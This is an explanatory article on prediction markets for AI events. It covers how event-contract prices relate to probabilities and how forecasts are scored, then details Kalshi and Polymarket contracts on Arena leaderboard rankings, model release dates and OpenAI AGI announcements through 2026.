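# Prediction Markets on AI Progress, and How AI Forecasters Compare with Them

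## What is a prediction market, and what does its price mean?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. The usual kind, the event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price therefore lies between $0 and $1, and traders and journalists commonly read it as a probability. Bettors traded on presidential elections at New York's curb exchanges from the 1880s to the 1940s, and the University of Iowa opened a small electronic market for the 1988 election. Today's two largest real-money venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on sport, elections, economic data and artificial intelligence. The AI contracts cover questions such as which company will have the top-ranked model, when a model will come out and what governments will do. Systems built on language models now give probabilities for many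 of the same events, and researchers often judge those forecasts against the market's price.

### From purchase to payout

A hypothetical Yes contract pays $1 if Company A's model holds first place on a named leaderboard at noon on December 31. One trader buys it for 40 cents, and a second trader takes the other side by paying 60 cents for a No contract, which pays $1 if Company A is not first. The venue holds the combined $1 until the result is known, then pays it to the trader who was right. The venue has no stake in the outcome.

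The Yes buyer stands to gain 60 cents or lose 40. If she puts the probability at *q*, her expected profit is 0.60*q* − 0.40(1 − *q*), or *q* − 0.40. She should buy if she thinks the event is more than 40% likely (somewhat more, to cover the exchange's fee). She doesn't have to wait until December 31 to collect a profit. If the price reaches 55 cents in November, she can sell and keep the 15 cents. Being able to sell early matters more for contracts with distant deadlines, since money locked up for years could have earned interest elsewhere.

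A prediction market ends with resolution, the decision on whether the event happened under the contract's written rules. Kalshi files each contract's rules with its regulator, naming the source it will use to settle the question, and its staff apply them. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, in which a proposed result stands unless someone challenges it, and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes.

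A contract's wording can affect how it settles more than the event itself does. In February 2026, traders on Kalshi could bet that Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by the end of the month. US and Israeli strikes killed him on February 28, but the rules made an exception for death, so Kalshi settled at the last price before he died instead of paying $1. It later reimbursed fees and net losses. In July 2025, a Polymarket contract with more than $237 million in trading depended on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit to a NATO summit. Many news outlets called his outfit a suit, but UMA's voters still settled on No. A price is at best the probability that a contract will resolve Yes, and a reader who has seen only the headline question may have a different event in mind.

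### Orders, spread and open interest

On both large venues, traders set prices through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The highest price any buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. An order to buy No at 60 cents is the same as an order to sell Yes at 40, because whoever accepts it ends up with a Yes contract for 40 cents.

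Polymarket's documentation gives an example that fits the contract above. The best bid for Yes is 34 cents and the best ask is 40. The site displays the midpoint, 37 cents, as a 37% probability, though no one can buy or sell at that price without waiting. Our trader pays 40 cents, and if she sells a minute later she gets 34, losing 15% of her stake even if there has been no news. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which may be out of date.

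So the spread is a rough measure of how precisely a price indicates a probability. Someone who thinks the probability is 35% and someone who thinks it is 39% both have no reason to accept either offer in that book, so the price doesn't reveal which estimate traders hold. According to Kalshi's glossary, heavily traded markets tend to have tighter spreads. Where trading is light, anyone who leaves a standing offer risks trading with someone who knows more, whatever the rules on insider trading, and so asks for a wider margin. The best price also applies only to the quantity offered at it. If the 40-cent ask covers 50 contracts and the next seller wants 46 cents, anyone buying more than 50 will pay at least 46 cents for each additional contract.

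Two other figures, volume and open interest, help show how much money traders have put into a market. Volume counts every trade, while open interest counts the unsettled contracts that people hold. If the Yes buyer sells her contract to a third person, volume rises by one and open interest stays the same. Open interest rises only when a new Yes and a new No are created together. Each contract is worth $1 at settlement, so 10,000 open contracts on Kalshi mean $10,000 at stake, as the data vendor Allium explains. Open interest better measures how much traders have committed, because a few accounts can produce a lot of volume by trading the same contracts back and forth.

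### Why people read the price as a probability

Traders can profit by correcting a price they think is wrong. Suppose the price is 40 cents and a trader has good reason to think the probability is 50%. She expects to earn 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader with good reason to think it is 30% sells, which pushes the price down. The resulting price should reflect what both of them know. Economists usually trace this idea to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that a price can combine information scattered among many people.

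Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, thought that argument too vague to license the word "probability", and worked out what the price would be in a simple market where traders disagree. His traders care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets. Each of them therefore puts her entire budget on Yes if her belief is above the price *p*, and her entire budget on No if it is below, however small the difference. A dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances only when

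(share of money that believes more than *p*) / *p* = (share that believes less than *p*) / (1 − *p*),

and since the two shares add up to one, the first share must equal *p*. At 40 cents, then, 40% of the money belongs to people who think the event more than 40% likely. The price reveals nothing else about what they believe. The optimists might be barely above 40% while everyone else thinks the event impossible, which gives an average belief of about 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Or the pessimists might be just under 40% while the optimists are certain, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 64%. In general the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 50 cents that is a range from 25% to 75%.

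The weak point is the betting behaviour. Few people stake everything they have on a disagreement of one percentage point. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave their traders a dislike of risk instead, in the standard form of logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar matters less the richer a person already is. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

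*x* = *y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

contracts, and a negative number means that she sells. With $1,000 and a belief of 50%, she buys about 417 contracts at 40 cents, for $167. With a belief of 45% she buys half as many. Because the size of each bet is proportional to the size of the disagreement, buying and selling cancel out exactly when the price equals the average belief.

If rich and poor traders believe different things, that average weights their beliefs by wealth. For example, if one trader has $9,000 and believes the probability is 30%, and another has $1,000 and believes it is 80%, the price settles at 35 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 55%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the weighted figure may be the better forecast if the first trader earned her money by being right in the past.

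Logarithmic utility is a convenient choice, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other utility functions. With beliefs spread evenly over ten percentage points, the gap between price and average belief was typically within one point. The gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near $0 and $1, and it grew as opinions spread out. Traders who hardly mind risk pull prices towards 50 cents, which makes longshots too expensive, while very cautious traders push prices towards the extremes. Manski's traders, who do not mind risk at all, consistently produced the largest gaps, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his case a "worst-case scenario".

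They also had some field evidence from the 2004 US election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought him the likelier winner. The polls measured how many people favored Bush's chances, not how likely they thought his victory was, so if everyone had given him a 55% chance, the result would have been 100%. Under a range of assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion, the average belief consistent with both figures was between 54% and 59%. This evidence is indirect because it assumes that traders believed what the public believed, but it is hard to reconcile with errors as large as Manski's bounds allow.

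By the final version of his paper, Manski had accepted the logarithmic result but still argued that a price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. This leaves little disagreement between the two sides. In a busy market, a price of 40 cents can reasonably be read as an average belief within a few points of 40%, but a price of 3 cents is much less reliable. Zitzewitz told Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, that some professional firms now make a business of trading against small traders' habits, such as paying too much for longshots. Both models also leave out hedging. A company that would lose heavily if an event happened may pay 45 cents for a contract it thinks has a 40% chance of paying out, as people do with insurance, and enough such buyers would hold the price above anyone's estimate of the probability.

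*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied to Manski more bluntly. It conceded that the price need not be the average belief and asked who had ever said it was. It argued that the price predicts well, and that Manski had offered no better way of combining what people know. Testing whether prices predict well requires a record of outcomes and a way to score the prices against them.

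### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 40% | did not happen (0) | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |
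| 20% | happened (1) | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The squared errors sum to 0.81, which gives a Brier score of 0.27 over the three forecasts. That is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, because one confident forecast was wrong, although the other two were decent.

The Brier score squares the error so that a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event has probability *q* and reports *f*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which is smallest when *f* = *q*. Even a forecaster who reports the true probability has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.24 for an event with a 40% chance and under 0.05 for one with a 5% chance. A low Brier score may therefore only mean that the questions were easy, so two forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

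Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contest that ran on this principle. Players of Probability Football gave a probability *q* of a win in every American football game of the season and earned 100 − 400(*w* − *q*)² points a game, where *w* was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the Brier score, rescaled so that higher is better and a forecast of 50% earns nothing. In 2003, two mock entrants that copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and one from a play-money market, finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

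A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Likewise, contracts priced at 40 cents are calibrated if about 40 in every 100 pay out. Calibration can't be judged from a single contract, and even 100 are few, because with a true rate of 40%, chance alone will often produce 35 or 45 payouts. Two forecasters can also be equally well calibrated but differ in accuracy. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Another who gives half of the events a 90% chance and the rest 10%, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

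In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. Four betting markets without limits on stakes, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), while three well-known models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. A constant forecast of 57 to 59% for the winner would have scored about as well as the markets, and a constant 50% forecast about as well as the models. Because the gap comes from one national result, it is only modest evidence that the markets forecast better. Kalshi's state forecasts are stronger evidence, since they beat those of the poll models that published them in all seven battleground states, although state results tend to move together.

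Prices were less accurate where bets were capped or little money was traded. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, worse than the markets where well-informed traders could bet as much as they liked. Kalshi's prices were good in the same election where a lot of money was trading, but in 24 races for the House of Representatives it opened contracts only six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total. Its prices for those races scored 0.241, worse than the FiveThirtyEight model's 0.192, and a trader who had believed the model would have made money.

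### The venues

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange where customers trade in dollars. Polymarket, founded in 2020, uses cryptocurrency. An operator matches the orders, and a blockchain records their settlement. After Polymarket reached a settlement with the federal regulator, it barred US customers from 2022 until December 2025. It now has a US platform as well.

Manifold and Metaculus also come up often in forecasting, but neither involves real-money trading. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and users write most of the questions. An early comparison cited by Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that play-money markets were about as accurate as real-money markets in sport. Metaculus has no trading. Its users enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and it scores users on their record. A 40% forecast on Metaculus therefore has no bid, ask or spread,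 and nobody can buy at that figure.

Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) puts trading in October 2026 at $98 billion on Kalshi and $15 billion on Polymarket. The Polymarket figure matches that of its US platform alone. The Kalshi data that Chernikova cites overstate the money spent because they count contracts at face value, so a 40-cent purchase adds a dollar. In the 30 days before November 20, sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

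The legal status of prediction markets in the United States is unsettled. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are "swaps", a kind of derivative regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and that state gambling laws do not apply to them. One federal appeals court sided with Kalshi in April 2026. Another sided with Nevada in August and held that trading the contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). By early November, three appeals courts had split two to one and three petitions were before the Supreme Court, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). Utah had also charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. On December 4, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts that involve certain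 listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

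## Which AI events can be bet on, and how are model rankings and release dates priced?

AI contracts make up a very small part of both large venues. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects the trades on Polymarket's first exchange from November 2022 to April 2026 and sorts about a million markets, each a single yes-or-no question, by topic. Science and technology, the category that includes AI, had 3,969 markets, compared with 483,663 for sport and 21,700 for politics. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) defines the categories differently and counts 20,330 science markets on Polymarket, compared with 357,359 for sport and 46,883 for politics. Neither count separates AI from the rest of science.

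Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) comes closest to counting AI markets alone. Its author, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, found "some dozens" of them on Kalshi and Polymarket up to March 8, 2026, with $25 million traded on which lab would have the top model. That total is too low to cover all such trading, since DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), a trade site's tally from the two venues' data feeds, gives $29 million for Polymarket's January 2026 contract alone. The total may be low because he first limited his sample to markets he thought potentially useful.

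By that tally, Polymarket's monthly best-model contracts drew about $143 million from January to October 2026, and Kalshi's about $10 million. Polymarket's April contract drew $21 million, roughly a quarter of 1% of the $9 billion that Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) reports for Polymarket's international site that month. Pew also found that since July 2024 sport had made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics had made up 4% and 32%. Kalshi's best-model contracts for October 2026 drew $96,867, about a millionth of the $98 billion that Everything-PR gives for the whole exchange that month. Volume on Polymarket's monthly contract fell from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026.

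Most of the AI contracts with known volumes concern rankings, but traders can also bet on when a lab will release a named model, whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster, and the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips. Kalshi has a contract on LiveBench's coding scores, and the venues also list contracts on AI laws and announcements of artificial general intelligence. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket advertised a "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). That probability is hard to interpret without a definition of a burst bubble.

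Traders can also bet on company valuations. On November 4, 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed a 65.5% chance of a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. The market had drawn $319,365 since August. The 65.5% was the midpoint of a wide spread, with buyers paying 68.3 cents and sellers receiving 62.7. Buying one Yes contract on each of the eight outcomes would have cost $1.14, although only one could pay $1.

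### The "best AI model" contract, clause by clause

The best-known AI contracts depend on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking based on users' votes. According to Contrary Research, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one before seeing which models wrote them. Arena ignores votes cast after the names appear.

Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. Kalshi's terms call these scores Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of

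1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their direct contests. On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,539 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,528. An 11-point lead works out at 51.6% of votes. A contract can therefore pay $1 or nothing on a difference that a user comparing a few answers would never notice.

DeFi Rate explains that the two venues' markets for December 31, 2026 use the same leaderboard but different rules. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the binding terms for its contract, gives the exact order of tie-breaks.

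| Clause | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of each contract | One named model | A company, through any of its eligible models |
| Time of the check | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| Leaderboard | Text, style control off | Text, style control off |
| First criterion | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Ties | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | Higher score, including unrounded digits, then alphabetical order of companies |
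| Leaderboard unavailable | Kalshi determines payouts under its rulebook | First check after it returns; "Other" if it never does |

Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, meant to offset voters' tendency to prefer long, neatly laid-out ones. Both venues' main contracts use the unadjusted scores, so a trader has to switch style control off on the leaderboard to see the ranking used to settle them. In April 2026, Polymarket ran short contracts on each version. The one recorded in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* used scores with style control off, and the one in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* used scores with it on. Their wording was otherwise nearly identical.

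Even with the ranking clause, the contract goes to the model with the highest score, as long as ties go to the higher score. Arena gives each score a margin of error, and a model's Rank (UB), short for upper bound, is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own. Several models with overlapping margins can share first place. The model with the highest score always ranks first, alone or tied, because no other model's margin can lie entirely above its own. Polymarket's weekly contracts moved from the "Score" column in April 2026 to the "Rank" column in May, which should not have changed who won, provided that ties still went to the higher score.

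Ties mattered under an older Kalshi rule. *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a page on the brokerage app Robinhood, listed a Kalshi contract on the question "Who will have the top-ranked LLM [large language model] on Dec 31, 2025?" If two models tied under Rank (UB), every contract in the group would resolve No. A trader who picked the highest-scoring model could therefore lose if its lead was too small to be statistically clear.

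Unlisted models have been a larger source of losses on Kalshi. Each contract names one model, and a model without a contract can finish first. This happened in July, September and October 2026, so every listed contract settled No. The July contracts had drawn $1.7 million. Anthropic won Polymarket's contract in July and September, so traders who had backed the company there were paid, while a trader who had bought every listed Claude model on Kalshi got nothing.

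For the same reason, the prices of Kalshi's Claude contracts don't add up to a probability for Anthropic. A price difference between the venues isn't a guaranteed profit either. Suppose a trader buys Gemini 4 Carbon on Kalshi and bets against Google on Polymarket, thinking that one of the two bets must pay. If Argon finishes first, she loses both. She could also lose both if Carbon fell behind another Google model in the hours around the checks.

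Even contracts on the same venue can have different resolution rules. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, Polymarket would use another source if Arena became permanently unavailable. Under the December rules reported by DeFi Rate, the contract would instead resolve to "Other".

### Leading on a date, or at any time before it

Some contracts pay out if a company leads at any time before a deadline. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a bet on an organization wins if that organization has the top-ranked model at the 10 a.m. check on any day between the contract's opening and the stated date. A tie does not count. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* uses the same daily check for contracts on whether any model's score passes a given level.

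A company that leads at the deadline has also led at some time before it, so under matching rules the "at any time" contract should cost at least as much as the deadline contract. The difference can be large. In mid-May 2026, a copy of Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* showed Google at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%. The percentages for all 14 companies added up to 250%, because several companies can each lead for a day. In late July, Polymarket's contracts on who would "have the best AI model at the end of December 2026" cost 12 cents for Google, 9 for OpenAI and 3 for xAI, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Part of the gap must come from the ten weeks between the two sets of prices, during which Anthropic kept its lead.

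Neither set of contracts had drawn much money. The May contracts had drawn $14,247 in total, and Alibaba was priced at 9% with no trades. Google's year-end contract had drawn about $1,400 by late July. The same group included placeholders named "Company B" and "Company D", priced at 50 cents each with no trades. Those prices aren't forecasts, because 50 cents is the midpoint when nobody has made a serious offer on either side.

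Contracts on scores work in the same way, and a set of them at different thresholds gives a rough probability distribution. In early June 2026, Solflare's *AI capability growth before July?* listed contracts that paid if a model's Arena score, with style control off, reached a certain level before July 1. The prices were 99% for at least 1,500, 87% for at least 1,525 and 67% for at least 1,550. The differences between these prices give a 12% chance that the highest score would fall between 1,500 and 1,525, and a 20% chance that it would fall between 1,525 and 1,550. The leading model's score was still only 1,539 on November 24, so the 67% looks too high in hindsight, although Arena re-estimates scores as votes come in, and an earlier score might have come down since.

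Polymarket has a similar set of contracts for the end of 2026, which count any score reached by 11:59 p.m. on December 31. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* showed $95,000 of trading over the life of the five contracts and $38 in the latest day.

### Why the "best" model may not lead elsewhere

On October 13, 2026, Polymarket's contract on which company would have the best AI model at the end of October priced Google at 70%, Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*).

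Rankings were different on LiveBench, which scores models on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI models held four of the top six places in its coding average on August 27, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Google's best entry was sixteenth. Models released in the six weeks between the two dates may explain some of the difference. Still, the Polymarket price gave the chance that an OpenAI model would score highest in users' votes on text answers, with no adjustment for style, so the contract could have resolved No even if OpenAI had the best coding model that month.

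Models from one company can change places in the same way. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, took Anthropic to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But Kalshi's best-model contracts for April, May and June all settled on the older Claude Opus 4.6, in its "thinking" version. In August, Claude Fable 5 led LiveBench's coding ranking while Claude Opus 5 won Kalshi's Arena contract. None of this affected the payout on Polymarket, because all these models belonged to Anthropic.

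Asterisk harshly criticizes all of these contracts, arguing that Arena is not a credible measure because it relies on votes instead of objective scores, and that Kalshi's weekly contracts cover too short a period to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a policy. The objection to the weekly contracts is hard to answer. The objection to Arena depends on what a reader wants to know, since users' preferences matter to a company that sells a chatbot even if they are a poor guide to which model writes the best code. A contract also needs a public result at a fixed time, and Arena provides one every day.

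### Prices through 2026

For most of 2026, contracts for the current week or month were priced close to certainty, and prices moved sharply when a new model took the lead. Robinhood's *Best AI in Jan 2026* and *Best AI this week*, both resold Kalshi contracts, show the first change of leader. Both were bets on who would have "the top-ranked LLM" on a given date, based on Arena's text scores without style control. The Polymarket prices are from its monthly series on "Which company has best AI model" at the end of the month.

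| Date of price | Venue and deadline | Highest prices | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kalshi, January 31 | Gemini 97¢, ChatGPT 2¢, Claude 1¢ | Robinhood |
| Early February | Kalshi, February 7 | Claude 99¢, Gemini 2¢ | Robinhood |
| Late April | Polymarket, April 30 | Anthropic 100% | DeFi Rate |
| Mid-May | Kalshi, May 23 | Claude 97¢, ChatGPT 3¢, Gemini 3¢ | Robinhood |
| Early July | Kalshi, July 6 | Claude 98¢, ChatGPT 2¢ | Robinhood |
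| Early August | Kalshi, August 10 | Claude 98¢ | Robinhood |
| October 13 | Polymarket, October 31 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% | 吳 |
| November 24 | Polymarket, November 30 | Google 97.25%, Anthropic 1.45% | DeFi Rate |

The early-February change followed the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5. The research site Octagon attributed a price jump on Kalshi around that time to the release. It argued that social media played little part, because the celebrity posts that might have explained the jump came weeks later.

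Other releases had much less effect. Opus 4.7 came out when Anthropic was already the favorite for April, so its price had almost no room to rise. In the same week, xAI gave some subscribers a test version of Grok 4.3, which did not threaten the lead on Arena. Meta's launch of its Muse Wonder models before October 13 raised the company's price from about 1.5% to 3.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, entered the text leaderboard in third place, behind two other Google models. This slightly improved Google's chances in the company contract, which any of the three models could now win, but it did not help a trader who held Carbon on Kalshi.

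The smallest prices in the table can overstate a model's chances. Kalshi's minimum price step in these contracts is one cent, so a model with no realistic chance still shows at 1¢. The one-cent minimum and the spread are why the five prices for February 7 add up to $1.04. Figures on aggregator sites can also be wrong. DeFi Rate's April page showed no trading in a contract for which its later tally lists $21 million in volume.

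The traders' near-certainty roughly matches the record of winners. Polymarket's monthly contract settled on Google from August 2025 to January 2026, on Anthropic from February to September, and on Google again in October. The winner changed in two of the 14 month-to-month transitions, or about once in seven. If changes came at random at that rate, the leader would have about a 96.5% chance of keeping its place for a week, close to the 97 to 99 cents that traders paid. The chance of no change over five months would be (6/7)⁵, or 46%. Two changes are far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and traders often have some idea of whether a release is near, but the calculation shows how a 98-cent favorite for this week can be close to an even bet for the end of the year.

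October was an exception among the monthly contracts. Anthropic had won eight months in a row, and with 18 days left, traders still gave companies other than Google a 30% chance. Google won. Six days before the November deadline, traders gave Google a chance above 97% for that month.

Few prices are available for December. DeFi Rate reported on November 24 that Gemini 4 Carbon was leading Kalshi's December contract, but on December 1 the site had no current Kalshi price, and Polymarket had not yet listed its monthly contract. The year-end prices from late July, which had Google at 12 cents, predate Google's return to first place, so they don't reflect the position in December.

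### Release dates

Traders also bet on when the next model will be released, since new models usually cause the changes in the ranking. Under Kalshi's terms, these contracts pay if a named organization releases a named model "to the public" after the contract opens and before a stated date. Kalshi uses the organization itself as the source for the result. The organization's staff may know the date in advance, which makes these contracts an obvious target for insider trading.

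The phrase "to the public" is ambiguous. In April, xAI released a test version of Grok 4.3 only to subscribers of its SuperGrok Heavy plan. Anyone could pay to join, but a stricter reader might require general availability. A model can also be withdrawn after release. According to 商傳媒, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1. On a plain reading of Kalshi's terms, three days of public access before the deadline would be enough for a Yes, because the phrase doesn't require the model to stay available.

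Model names also complicate these contracts. In late August, Google was still struggling to get Gemini 3.5 Pro to its internal performance targets, yet Gemini 3.7 Flash was already on LiveBench. Flash and Pro are separate versions of Gemini, and their numbers do not follow a single order of release. A contract on "Gemini 3.5" therefore has to specify whether any version counts, and whether a model with a higher number does. Kalshi's release terms define the model only as "an AI model", so which release counts depends mostly on the name written into each contract.

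On August 8, a copy of Polymarket's AI page showed "GPT-6 released by…?" at 88% for December 31, 2026. By November 19, Arena had added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to its coding rankings. Most people would call both of them GPT-6 models, but they might not qualify under a contract that required a model called exactly "GPT-6". A trader needs to know whether such models qualify before comparing 88% with her own estimate.

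Venues often list several deadlines for one model, and together the prices contain more information than any of them does alone. In a hypothetical example, a contract on release "by 31 August" costs 40 cents and one on release "by 30 September" costs 64 cents. The difference, 24 cents, is the price of a release in September. For that to happen, August has to pass without one, which has a probability of 60%. The chance of a release in September if there was none before is therefore

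(0.64 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 40%.

So the price rises from 40 to 64 cents even though traders give a release a 40% chance by the end of August and, if it hasn't happened by then, the same 40% chance in September. If August ends without a release and traders learn nothing else, the September contract should fall from 64 cents to about 40. A reader who saw only the price might mistake this fall for a sign of bad news about the model.

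A trader can bet on this conditional forecast by combining the two contracts so that her stake is refunded if the model is released before September. She buys one September Yes at 64 cents and sells one August Yes at 40 cents. This pair costs 24 cents and pays $1 only if the release comes in September. She then spends another 16 cents on four-tenths of an August Yes, which brings her total cost to 40 cents. (If the venue sells only whole contracts, she can buy ten pairs and four August contracts.) If the release comes by the end of August, she gets her 40 cents back. If it comes in September, she gets $1, and if it comes later, she gets nothing.

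Bid-ask spreads make this calculation less precise. If the August contract is quoted at 38 to 42 cents and the September contract at 62 to 66, the conditional probability could be as low as (0.62 − 0.42) / 0.58, or 34%, and as high as (0.66 − 0.38) / 0.62, or 45%. The calculation also assumes that both contracts define a release in the same way. If the August contract required general availability and the September one accepted a test version, part of the 24-cent difference would come from the looser definition.

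## Can a market price the arrival of AGI?

Both large venues offer bets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The payouts depend on the narrower question of whether OpenAI announces that it has built AGI.

Kalshi's version is titled "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" One contract's rule, as copied on Solflare's page of the same name in April 2026, begins "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029" and lists OpenAI as the source for the outcome. Other contracts in the group have earlier deadlines. That month the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030.

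Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by December 31, 2026, that OpenAI "has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)". The main source for settling the contract is OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. In mid-June 2026, Yes traded at 12 to 13 cents, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records. None of the earlier contracts of this kind paid out. Octagon lists Kalshi's 2024 and 2025 versions as settled on No, and Yes traded at a tenth of a cent late in Polymarket's 2025 version.

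Either the announcement or the capability can come without the other. Another lab might also develop AGI first, in which case a trader who correctly forecast AGI would still lose a bet on OpenAI. That is plausible. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that two markets on the play-money site Manifold had Google DeepMind as the favorite to develop AGI first. Manifold's traders also gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. Kalshi's 44% for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 looks high by comparison. The two figures are months apart and come from different groups of traders, but both could be reasonable on the same day if traders expected OpenAI to claim AGI early.

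### Did OpenAI announce AGI in September 2026?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

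Polymarket's Yes holders have an arguable case. Brockman is plainly an official representative, and some of the press, including Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated his words as a claim that AGI had arrived. But a personal belief is not obviously a company announcement, and he didn't make it one when he had the chance. The No side has the stronger case on Kalshi, where the rule requires OpenAI itself to announce the achievement and doesn't mention representatives or press reports. The coverage left unclear whether either venue would pay Yes holders. The April and June prices above predate the briefing, so they are not current odds.

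If traders dispute the result, Kalshi's staff decide it on Kalshi, and UMA's token holders vote on it on the other venue. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A voter therefore has reason to choose the answer she expects others to choose, and on a question this vague, the headlines are an obvious guide to how they will vote.

Brockman's remark about contracts also affects how to interpret the prices. AGI was once a term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so declaring it could have had legal and financial consequences. Now that those consequences are gone, Siegler argues, the word has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use freely. This alone should make an announcement more likely, even if the models' capabilities stay the same.

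Tighter wording would help. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, asked whether any national government would declare by July 31, 2026, that AGI had been achieved in its country. The question's rules require the explicit term and a clear claim of achievement, give examples of phrases that qualify, and exclude statements by companies and individual researchers. But they accept either a formal announcement or a "major claim of achievement", and people could still argue over whether a remark like Brockman's from a head of government counts as the latter.

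### Questions about what the system can do

Metaculus has tried to define AGI by tests. Its best-known question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person using text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
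- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions called MMLU, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

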